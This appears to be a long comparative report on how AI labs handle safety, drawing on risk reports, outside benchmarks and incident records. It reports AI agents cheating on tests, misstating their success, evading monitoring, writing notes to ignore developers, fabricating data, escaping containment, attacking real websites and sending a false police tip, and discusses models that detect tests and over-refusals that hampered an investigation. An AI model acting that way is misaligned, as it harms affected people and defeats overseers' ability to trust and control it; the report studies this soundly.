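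The August report is 186 pages long. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an explanation on LessWrong, points out that the section on misalignment is the most formal. In it, Anthropic divides its argument into eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Dividing the argument this way makes it easier for a critic to find the weakest step.

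In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR staff members Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

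If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a careless lab with an equally weak model could truthfully report a low risk too. The conclusion that the risk is low also becomes less reliable as models become more capable. So Anthropic's "low" rating is poor evidence that its safety practice works, although its decision to publish a detailed argument and let METR criticise it is a different kind of evidence.

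Jurkovic and colleagues call the October review relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

METR had much more access for its next review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, while Anthropic had judged that they had not. This matters because crossing the threshold can oblige Anthropic to commission an outside review. Anthropic invited METR voluntarily, but a less willing company could avoid such a review by judging that its models had not crossed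 the threshold.

A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), looked at how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz considers this a strong reason to treat the newer Mythos 5.2 as having crossed the threshold, and objects to Anthropic's decision that it had not. Readers can't easily settle the dispute because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which it said was to avoid helping other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public must rely on METR's judgement on the question where METR and Anthropic came closest to disagreeing.

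Even a lab that intends to report accurately can be wrong about its own safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the report, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its automated filters. Anthropic retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Its earlier assurances had therefore rested partly on a protection that was not fully working, and readers of the earlier documents could not have known this.

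## How the models behave in outside tests

Anthropic overlooked the gap in its own filter for eleven months, which is a good reason to want evidence that doesn't depend on the lab. Outsiders can give every released model the same tasks and record what it does. They can do this just as easily when a lab publishes no system card, and a lab can't improve its results by describing its precautions well. Outside tests are therefore a fairer way to compare old and new labs than grading their documents.

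Outside tests leave out most of what a lab does, including how well it protects its weights and whether it would delay a release after a bad result. A model may also score well because it isn't capable enough to find a shortcut, rather than because the lab was careful.

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside testers now get days instead of weeks to test a model before launch, and that testers often share one connection whose usage limits rule out large tests.

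### Cheating on ordinary tasks

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, a security start-up, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks, and the company keeps their contents private so that they stay out of training data. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent passes the checks on its work without properly doing the job. NIST, the US standards institute, links the problem to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results. If a training task has a loophole, the model may learn to use it.

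In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) explains that Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent told to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. Each model faced 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran every variant five times. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

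The table combines figures from Gray Swan, Faisal and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

| Model | Lab | Group | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Established | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | Established | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Newer (disputed) | 4.1% |
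| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Newer (disputed) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | Established | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Newer (disputed) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | Established | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Z.ai, Moonshot, Nvidia | Only Z.ai is among the nine (established) | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | Newer | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | Established | 62.8% |

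Neither article gives a rate for Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta or Mistral. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, is not one of the nine labs, but it is a useful comparison for Z.ai because it was founded four years later, in 2023. Both companies' models were in the lower part of the ranking.

OpenAI's and Grok's results suggest that established labs behave more safely than newer ones, but a lab's age can't explain differences between its own models. Google's best and worst models in the table are 55 points apart, slightly more than the 50 points between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5.

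Ranked by their best models, the labs run OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Z.ai and xAI. The order in the AI Safety Index is the same, except that Anthropic is first and OpenAI second. Ranked by their worst models, Google DeepMind comes last. A lab's best model is the better guide to what it knows how to do, and Google evidently knows how to build an agent that cheats in fewer than one run in ten. But Google also sells Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose users don't benefit from Neon's score.

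The exact order near the top is uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so it could be close to OpenAI's or Gemini 4 Neon's. An error that large can't explain the gap between the leading models and the bottom two.

Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models took the first four places. These ties don't show that the results are biased, and Gray Swan publishes the data for each model and environment. But the test items are private, so nobody else can repeat the test exactly.

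Rules meant to keep evaluators independent may miss subtler pressures. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, overlooks pending job offers in its employment check. He also argues that the standard can't stop a lab from using future access to its models to pressure evaluators. This second problem is smaller for tests of publicly available models, since a lab can't easily stop a paying customer from using them.

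Other tests found cheating in nearly every model, at very different rates. When the UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026, all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Cheating rates ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek's high rate fits the idea that newer labs do worse, but R1-Zero was an experiment in training by reinforcement learning alone, not the company's main product.

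Agents may often treat a shortcut as a legitimate solution. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites Thaman's finding that in 72 percent of cheating episodes the model wrote out a rationale for what it was doing. If agents misunderstand what the task allows, clearer instructions should help. Kouremetis tested this in *Every Model Cheats* (2026) on 22 models and 23 cybersecurity tasks. With no warning, the models cheated in 33 percent of attempts. A strict prompt that listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure cut this to 8.5 percent, although four models cheated more when warned.

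The wording of the instructions alone therefore changed the average rate almost fourfold. Gray Swan tested the models under its own instructions, so a company that words its prompts differently could see different rates and perhaps a different ranking. A low rate also doesn't mean that an agent will stay within its limits elsewhere. A British evaluation in August 2026 found that agents running on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had taken unauthorised actions online (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*).

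### Refusing harmful requests without refusing everything

A model can also do harm by helping a user who intends it. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that tests 56 models on harmful requests and on harmless ones about the same subjects. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Each model's score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests it refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusals.

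Suppose, for illustration, that refusing harmful requests made up two thirds of the score and answering harmless ones made up the rest. A model that refused 98 percent of harmful requests but answered only half of the harmless ones would score 82. A model that refused 90 percent and answered 95 percent would score about 92, even though it let through five times as many harmful requests. Whether that ranking is right depends on the harm. For instructions that could kill thousands of people, most readers would probably prefer the first model.

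Artificial Analysis limits the index to harms that almost everyone condemns, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, self-harm and child abuse. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement. The scores therefore depend less on the testers' politics, but a lab could score well and still sell a chatbot that flatters or manipulates its users.

Needless refusals can hurt people who are trying to prevent harm. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was investigating a cyberattack on its systems. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the safeguards on leading American models hindered the investigation, so the company used Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.2 instead. A test that counted only refusals would have scored this in the American models' favor.

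Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team led from Fudan University in Shanghai, used a wider range of tests in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro…*. They tested five chatbots with standard safety benchmarks, known attack methods, questions in 18 languages and checks against regulations such as the EU's AI Act. Higher scores mean safer behavior.

| Model | Lab | Standard benchmarks | Under attack | 18 languages | Regulatory rules |
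|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 91.6% | 54.3% | 77.5% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 88.1% | 41.2% | 67.0% | 73.5% |
| Doubao 1.8 | ByteDance | 82.1% | 31.4% | 51.8% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | Alibaba | 80.2% | 33.4% | 64.0% | 77.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | xAI | 66.6% | 46.4% | 46.0% | 46.0% |

GPT-5.2 led throughout, but it lost 37 points under attack. Ma and colleagues describe Grok as last or near-last on every measure, but in their own figures it scored second of the five models under attack. It had started with the lowest score and lost only 20 points. On tests that combined text with images, attacks made no real difference to Grok. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that its safeguards were shallow, which left less for an attack to defeat.

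Grok's score for languages may also be a misprint. It is identical to Grok's regulatory score to two decimal places, and the text ranks Doubao's 51.8 percent fifth out of five, which would be impossible if Grok had scored 46.0. Even if the score is a misprint, Grok would still come last on standard benchmarks and on regulatory rules. The Grok model tested was a cheaper, faster version of xAI's model, so comparing it with other labs' flagships isn't quite fair.

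Alibaba publishes little about safety and has no published safety framework, but on several measures its Qwen3-VL model surprisingly behaved about as well as Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It beat Gemini 3 Pro on regulatory rules and came second to GPT-5.2 on both tests with images. It did much worse under attack, so the lack of published documents may still mean that Alibaba hasn't done some of the safety work.

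### Google beside xAI

Google DeepMind is the oldest of the nine labs and one of the largest, but its models don't do consistently well in outside tests. This is evidence against the idea that age and size make models safer. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that the safeguards on Claude and GPT models were much harder to break than those on Grok and Google DeepMind's Gemini.

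Google does much better on indirect prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material an agent reads while working. Gray Swan estimates the chance that at least one of 15 attacks will succeed. InternetUA reports rates of 2.3 and 2.5 percent for two Gemini 4 models, the best results in the test, with Claude models close behind. The rate was 64.7 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3 percent for an open-weight model from Nvidia, a company founded in 1993. A Google model was also the most dishonest on another test in the same tracker.

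xAI's position also moves. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, from a security company, puts Grok 4.7 third on a security index with 93.3 points, behind two Claude models. This is the same Grok that cheated in half of Gray Swan's runs. It gives some support to xAI's statement that Grok 4.7 set records for blocking malicious requests, and it suggests that a lab can improve one kind of safeguard quickly while neglecting another. Three years of existence were apparently enough to do well on the part xAI worked on.

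OpenAI and Anthropic come out at or near the top much more consistently. OpenAI is an established lab and Anthropic's classification is disputed, so their lead is little evidence on whether age matters. There is also little evidence about the newer labs. Apart from Anthropic, xAI is the only newer lab among the nine that appears in Ma and colleagues' report, FAR.AI's comparison or the table of Gray Swan's cheating rates. Where newer labs appear to do worse in those tests, the results come from xAI alone.

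### Filters that open weights leave behind

Artificial Analysis asks every model the same questions. It tests closed models through the developer's own service, with whatever filters the developer has added, but runs open-weight models on its own machines without any safety filters.

A filter could make a closed model score much higher than an equally well-trained open one. Suppose two labs each train a model that refuses 80 percent of harmful requests. One lab releases its model openly with no filter. The other keeps its model closed and adds a filter that catches three quarters of the harmful requests the model doesn't refuse. Testers would record 95 percent of harmful requests as stopped for the closed model and 80 percent for the open one.

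Artificial Analysis's method is a fair way to measure the danger of an open-weight model, because someone who wants to misuse the model can run it without filters. The lab chose to release the weights and is responsible for the consequences. But a business that runs the same model behind its own filters would be safer than the score implies, and the score is a poor measure of how carefully the lab trained the model.

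Ubicloud, a cloud-computing company, published a comparison that instead excludes requests blocked by a provider's filter before the model sees them. With those requests excluded, open models matched the closed baseline models on standard benchmarks. The open models included DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, both from companies founded in 2023. A vendor's own study deserves some suspicion, and standard benchmarks are the easiest part of safety testing, since models scored much lower under attack in the Fudan-led report. Still, the result makes it plausible that missing filters explain part of the gap.

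Filters that look for dangerous subjects probably explain less of the gap between labs in tests of cheating or prompt injection, where the agent's own judgement matters more. In September 2025 CAISI, the US testing centre, reported that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from a user's task. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American models to win customers from Chinese ones, but Gray Swan's results for Kimi point the same way.

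Open weights affect both sides of the comparison, because the established labs Alibaba and Z.ai release many open models, as do the newer labs DeepSeek and Mistral. Open weights can't explain the poor results of Grok 4.7 or Gemini 3.8 Flash, since both models are closed.

### Models that recognise a test

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. In June 2026 Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, reported that several Chinese models can tell when they are being tested for safety and adjust their behaviour. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, names DeepSeek V4 Pro among them and gives Kimi K2.6 a score of 60 percent for this ability. The problem extends beyond China. A former METR researcher told Axios that models increasingly cheat and learn to tell when someone is evaluating them, while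 the people testing American models already have too little time.

If some models recognise when they are being tested, this can change the models' ranking as well as their scores. Suppose one model cheats in 20 percent of real tasks and of tests it doesn't recognise, but in only 2 percent of tests it does recognise. If it recognises three tests in four, it will cheat in 6.5 percent of test runs. A second model that never recognises tests and cheats in 10 percent of all tasks will look worse, although it cheats half as often in real tasks.

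More capable models are probably better at detecting when they are being tested, and the most capable ones come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Part of these labs' advantage could therefore come from their models behaving better during tests than they otherwise would, but nobody has measured how much. Models that detect a test don't always score better, though. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash may well have detected some of Gray Swan's tests, and they still cheated in more than half of the runs.

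Studying ordinary use avoids the artificial setting of a benchmark. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from a public dataset and some from the staff of Transluce, the research organisation that published the study. Agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of sessions and severely evaded monitoring in about 2 percent. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said the conversion was complete. However, users choose different agents for different work, so real sessions don't compare agents as fairly as a benchmark that gives them all the same tasks.

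## What the labs did when something went wrong

Real incidents can show how a company reacts after its own system has done something harmful, which tests can't. The questions to ask about each incident are what happened, who noticed, how long the company took to stop it and tell people, and what it changed afterwards. Several of these cases are still in court, so the plaintiffs' claims in them remain allegations.

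### Grok's images of real people

xAI's Grok answers users in public on X, Musk's social network. In December 2025 xAI gave all users tools to generate and edit images, and people used them to make realistic sexualised pictures of others without their consent. A global backlash followed in January, and researchers warned that some of the pictures appeared to show children. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, takes the December date from a lawsuit that Virginia filed on 23 November 2026. Oregon filed a similar suit the same day.

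Virginia's filing cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. According to O'Shei (2026), in *State lawsuits target missing guardrails in Grok*, the group estimated that Grok made three million sexualised images in ten days, about 23,000 of them depicting children, and that nearly 30 percent were still public a week later. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, Grok would have produced more than 200 sexualised images of children a day.

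Outsiders found the problem because anyone on X could see the pictures. On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. On 14 January, about two weeks after the surge began, it announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had opened an investigation. The European Commission opened another later that month.

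The company told the Associated Press that it had acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. It called sexual content involving minors abhorrent, and said it acts against the accounts responsible and notifies the police.

The states instead allege that xAI chose to have weak safeguards. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that the company removed industry-standard protections to win users for a lagging product, and marketed a "spicy mode" designed to produce nudity.

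New Mexico sued xAI and Elon Musk on 1 December. In its 83-page complaint, quoted in MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026), the state alleges that Grok made dozens of sexualised images of New Mexicans, some of them real children. Willis's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children* (2026) reports that SpaceX is also a defendant.

The state also alleges that employees, testers and users had repeatedly warned the company. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) notes that the state's press release doesn't date the warnings. If they came before December 2025, xAI launched the tools knowing the danger; otherwise, the complaint is only that the company reacted slowly.

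New Mexico is seeking $5,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer law, so even 100 violations would cost only $500,000. The greater threat to a company of SpaceX's size is the state's request that the defendants give up profits and change how they operate.

Inexperience is a poor explanation for what happened. O'Shei, an engineer, argues that blocking fake nudes made from uploaded photos is a well-understood practice. xAI was nearly three years old and had hired people from the older labs, so it almost certainly knew the methods.

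### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

OpenAI's models carried out the cyberattack that Hugging Face was investigating in July 2026. During an evaluation, the models gained internet access, exploited software flaws and reached a limited amount of private data. OpenAI has called it its most severe incident of this kind, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

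OpenAI slowed its own research in response. It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then restored the work one project at a time. In an August statement, OpenAI said meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold.

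More incidents emerged in September, not all of them through OpenAI's own reports. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received around 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

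On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from October 2025. In one, an unreleased model kept summaries for its own later use and wrote instructions in them to ignore developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. In another, a model looked for other people's leaked access keys and made up earnings data when it couldn't get the real figures.

OpenAI also set deadlines for disclosing future incidents. It will report clear cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, although complicated cases involving third parties can take longer. Staff can appeal to senior leaders if they are overruled on whether to disclose an incident. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that no industry-wide disclosure standard exists.

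Four days after that announcement, an internal research model found a gap in a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

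OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, and said it would not resume training the model involved. By the time Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart on 23 October, the company had barred internet access during training. It now monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That addresses the failed shutdown, but a person or system still has to give the order.

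On 28 September OpenAI also confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The company's own researchers had raised the concerns.

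This is some of the best evidence that researchers inside an established lab can delay a profitable product, but the delay was fairly short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. The company confirmed the story after The Wall Street Journal had broken it. It also had a political reason to look careful, because AI executives were due to meet President Trump the following day.

Age and experience did little to prevent the incidents themselves. Many security experts told Axios that basic controls could have stopped many of them. Chen conceded that OpenAI had lacked sufficient controls and said its models had improved faster than the company expected. The lack of controls is hard to excuse in a lab of OpenAI's age and size.

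### Claude on other people's websites

On 30 July, about a week after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models had also broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic found the cases itself by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs.

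Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts and reported that four models had reached the open internet, all in tests built by the same partner. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, a research model attacked outside systems, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. It notified everyone affected.

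That false assurance makes the models' behaviour look more forgivable, but Anthropic's follow-up weakens the excuse. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer the situation was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. The company considered the behaviour misaligned but narrow. The models had kept to the exercises they were given, hadn't tried to hide anything and had sometimes tried to stop.

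At first Anthropic looked less willing than OpenAI to slow down. In mid-August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Anthropic's position that a pause was not required. About two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after the July incidents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). This may have set Anthropic back about as much as the August pause did OpenAI, but outsiders learned of it only later.

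Anthropic also built a filter that checks for attempts to escape a test. According to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the filter blocks an attempt before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

None of this caught a smaller incident that had already happened on 18 July, when the company asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. Claude submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

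The police system flagged the tip as spam, so no detective acted on it. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". In Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they pointed out that such cases involve real victims and grieving families. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) also reports their criticism of the delay.

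One likely reason for the delay is that Anthropic's July review covered cybersecurity tests, whereas this was a different kind of task. The company published the case on 9 October along with others in which Claude had exploited flaws in outside servers or got around restrictions to reach paid data. It then switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

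The gravest harm that anyone has linked to Anthropic is an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which reportedly killed around 120 children. The Future of Life Institute cites a reported connection between the strike and Anthropic's technology. Anthropic had earlier given up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model. But when reporters asked about the strike, Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used the system, and that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a person had made the final decision. Anthropic can't tell whether its safeguards failed if it doesn't know how a customer used its model.

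### Google, Meta and the quieter labs

OpenAI and Google both face lawsuits from families who allege that a chatbot encouraged or affirmed a user's self-harm before the user died by suicide. The parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI denies responsibility, but it introduced parental controls the following month. In March 2026 a father in Florida sued Google over the death of his adult son. Google replied that Gemini had told the man it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis line many times.

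If the families are right, the companies' monitoring failed for weeks or months in private conversations that only the companies could have checked. That privacy makes the cases hard for outsiders to judge. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will also talk to many people in crisis, whether or not it makes their condition worse.

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta rulebook that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said the examples were mistaken, and removed them after the reporters asked about them. Meta's AI laboratory was 12 years old, and experienced legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, so the case resembles the allegations against xAI more than an accident at an inexperienced company.

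Alibaba's own researchers published its clearest case in *Let It Flow*, a technical paper from December 2025. During training, an agent opened a hidden connection to an outside machine and diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency, without being asked to do either. Alibaba's firewall detected the activity, and the researchers added safety examples to the training data. Alibaba deserves credit for reporting this voluntarily, though it did so in a long research paper rather than a public warning. A more serious accusation, made in the United States, is that leading Chinese AI firms have military ties, which Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny.

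There is little public record of how the other labs responded to problems. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database containing users' chat histories open on the internet, and DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz got in touch. This was an ordinary security lapse, so the quick response reveals little about how the company handles dangerous behaviour by a model. Mistral has no well-documented case of any kind to compare with the others. Both companies release open weights, so they can't monitor the copies that other people run. The lack of recorded harm could mean that their models caused little or that nobody was in a position to notice it.

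### Why a count of incidents misleads

A count of these cases would be misleading because it wouldn't adjust for how much people use each lab's models or how hard each lab looks for problems. It would put OpenAI and Anthropic, the two highest-rated labs, among the worst of the nine.

Suppose one lab's agents carry out 100 million tasks a month and cause harm once per ten million tasks, while another lab's agents carry out five million and cause harm once per million. The first lab has ten incidents a month and the second has five, although the second lab's agents are ten times as dangerous per task. If the first lab finds and publishes 80 percent of its incidents and the second only 20 percent, the public will hear of eight incidents at the safer lab and one at the more dangerous lab.

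Anthropic's search is an example of the second effect. The company searched 481 million transcripts and found four models that had reached the internet, something a company would almost never discover by chance. A lab that didn't search would have had nothing to report. OpenAI now lets any employee flag a suspected case, which will probably raise its total too, even if its models behave no worse.

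Some failures become public whatever the company does. Grok posted its images on a social network, where researchers could count them, and OpenAI's agents left messages on a public wiki. When an agent misbehaves inside a company's own systems, only the company can see the evidence. So xAI's record may look worse partly because its main product operates in public. That would not make the images less harmful, but it does make it less fair to compare xAI with a lab that serves businesses in private.

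### Speed, cost and repetition

Comparing what the labs did once they knew something had gone wrong is more informative. A company can't easily fake a fast response when outsiders know the dates, and a pause that delays its own products is more convincing than a promise. If the same kind of failure recurs after a company says it has fixed the problem, the fix was inadequate.

| Case | Group | Who noticed | Time until it ended | Time until people outside knew | What the company gave up or changed |
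|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI: Grok images | Newer | Users and researchers | About two weeks until the main restrictions | None; the images were public | Limits on image editing |
| OpenAI: training escape, September 2026 | Established | Its own monitor | Nearly three hours | Less than a week | Paused its most advanced work for 11 days |
| OpenAI: wiki posts | Established | Outside researchers | Not public | Until the researchers published | New disclosure rules |
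| Anthropic: break-ins during tests | Newer (disputed) | Its own review | Not public | Announced 30 July 2026 | Paused some training for several weeks |
| Anthropic: false police tip | Newer (disputed) | Anthropic | A single submission | About two months | Internal evaluations taken offline |
| Meta: chatbot rules | Established | Journalists | Removed after their questions | Until the journalists published | Deleted the passages |

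OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed frontier research, a much larger sacrifice than any publicly known from xAI or Meta. Age doesn't explain which labs accepted a real loss, since OpenAI is an established lab, Anthropic's status is disputed, and the two that gave up less include an older company, Meta, and a newer one, xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic may also have had more reason to stop, because their models had broken into other organisations' computers and neither company could be sure of preventing it from happening again.

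It is harder to judge whether a lab repeated a failure, because an incident that comes to light after a fix may have happened before it. The false police tip dates from 18 July, before Anthropic announced any of its changes, so it doesn't show that those changes failed. OpenAI's September escape does count as a repeat, because it came 33 days after the August announcement of tighter security and the model again reached an outside system it was supposed to be cut off from. This time the monitor worked, and the damage seems to have been much smaller than at Hugging Face.

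xAI has a history of repeated trouble too. In July 2025, five months before the image tools came out, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. The company apologised and blamed a change to the chatbot's instructions that had been active for about 16 hours. The two failures had different technical causes, but in both cases xAI put a change in front of the public without adequate protection against an obvious kind of abuse.

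The biggest change in reporting speed happened within one company, OpenAI. In June 2026 one of its agents got around restrictions on an Australian government site for Medicare statistics, and the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. The company made the September escape public within days. Its age and research staff were almost the same in both months, so they can't explain the improvement. More likely causes are the researchers who exposed the wiki posts, a Senate investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and the company's own new deadlines.

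## Safety staff and how dissent is handled

Experienced researchers can make a lab safer only if some of them look for dangers and managers act on what they find. Both happened when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. How common such cases are depends on how many safety staff each lab employs and what happens to them when they object.

### How many people work on safety

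In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to name their technical safety teams and say roughly how many full-time technical staff each had. Only Z.ai gave a number.

| Lab | Known safety teams | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team, safeguards and others | Not given |
| OpenAI | Safety Systems and Alignment, with at least eight subteams and projects | Not given |
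| Google DeepMind | None listed in the survey, though its safety and interpretability teams publish research | Not given |
| Meta | A preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team; an AI security team | Not given |
| Z.ai | Safety Center | 10 or more |
| Alibaba Cloud | Safety staff in the Qwen team and the security department | No survey answer |
| xAI | None that the reviewers could find | No survey answer |
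| DeepSeek, Mistral | None known | No survey answer |

The best figures for an American lab are old and come from people who worked at OpenAI. Jan Leike, who co-led its "superalignment" team on controlling AI smarter than people, said the team had about 20 people in 2023. OpenAI had about 770 employees late that year, so the team was less than 3 percent of the staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had once worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most tasks. He estimated that about 16 were left by that August.

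These estimates leave out most of the staff who build filters or train models to refuse harmful requests. Z.ai's figure mainly covers that work, so it isn't comparable to them. No lab publishes safety staff as a share of its researchers.

xAI did not answer the survey and doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the reviewers' finding that there was no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Somebody there must do some safety work, because the company has published test results on biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. But a company with a substantial team would have had an easy way to correct the impression.

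### Published safety research

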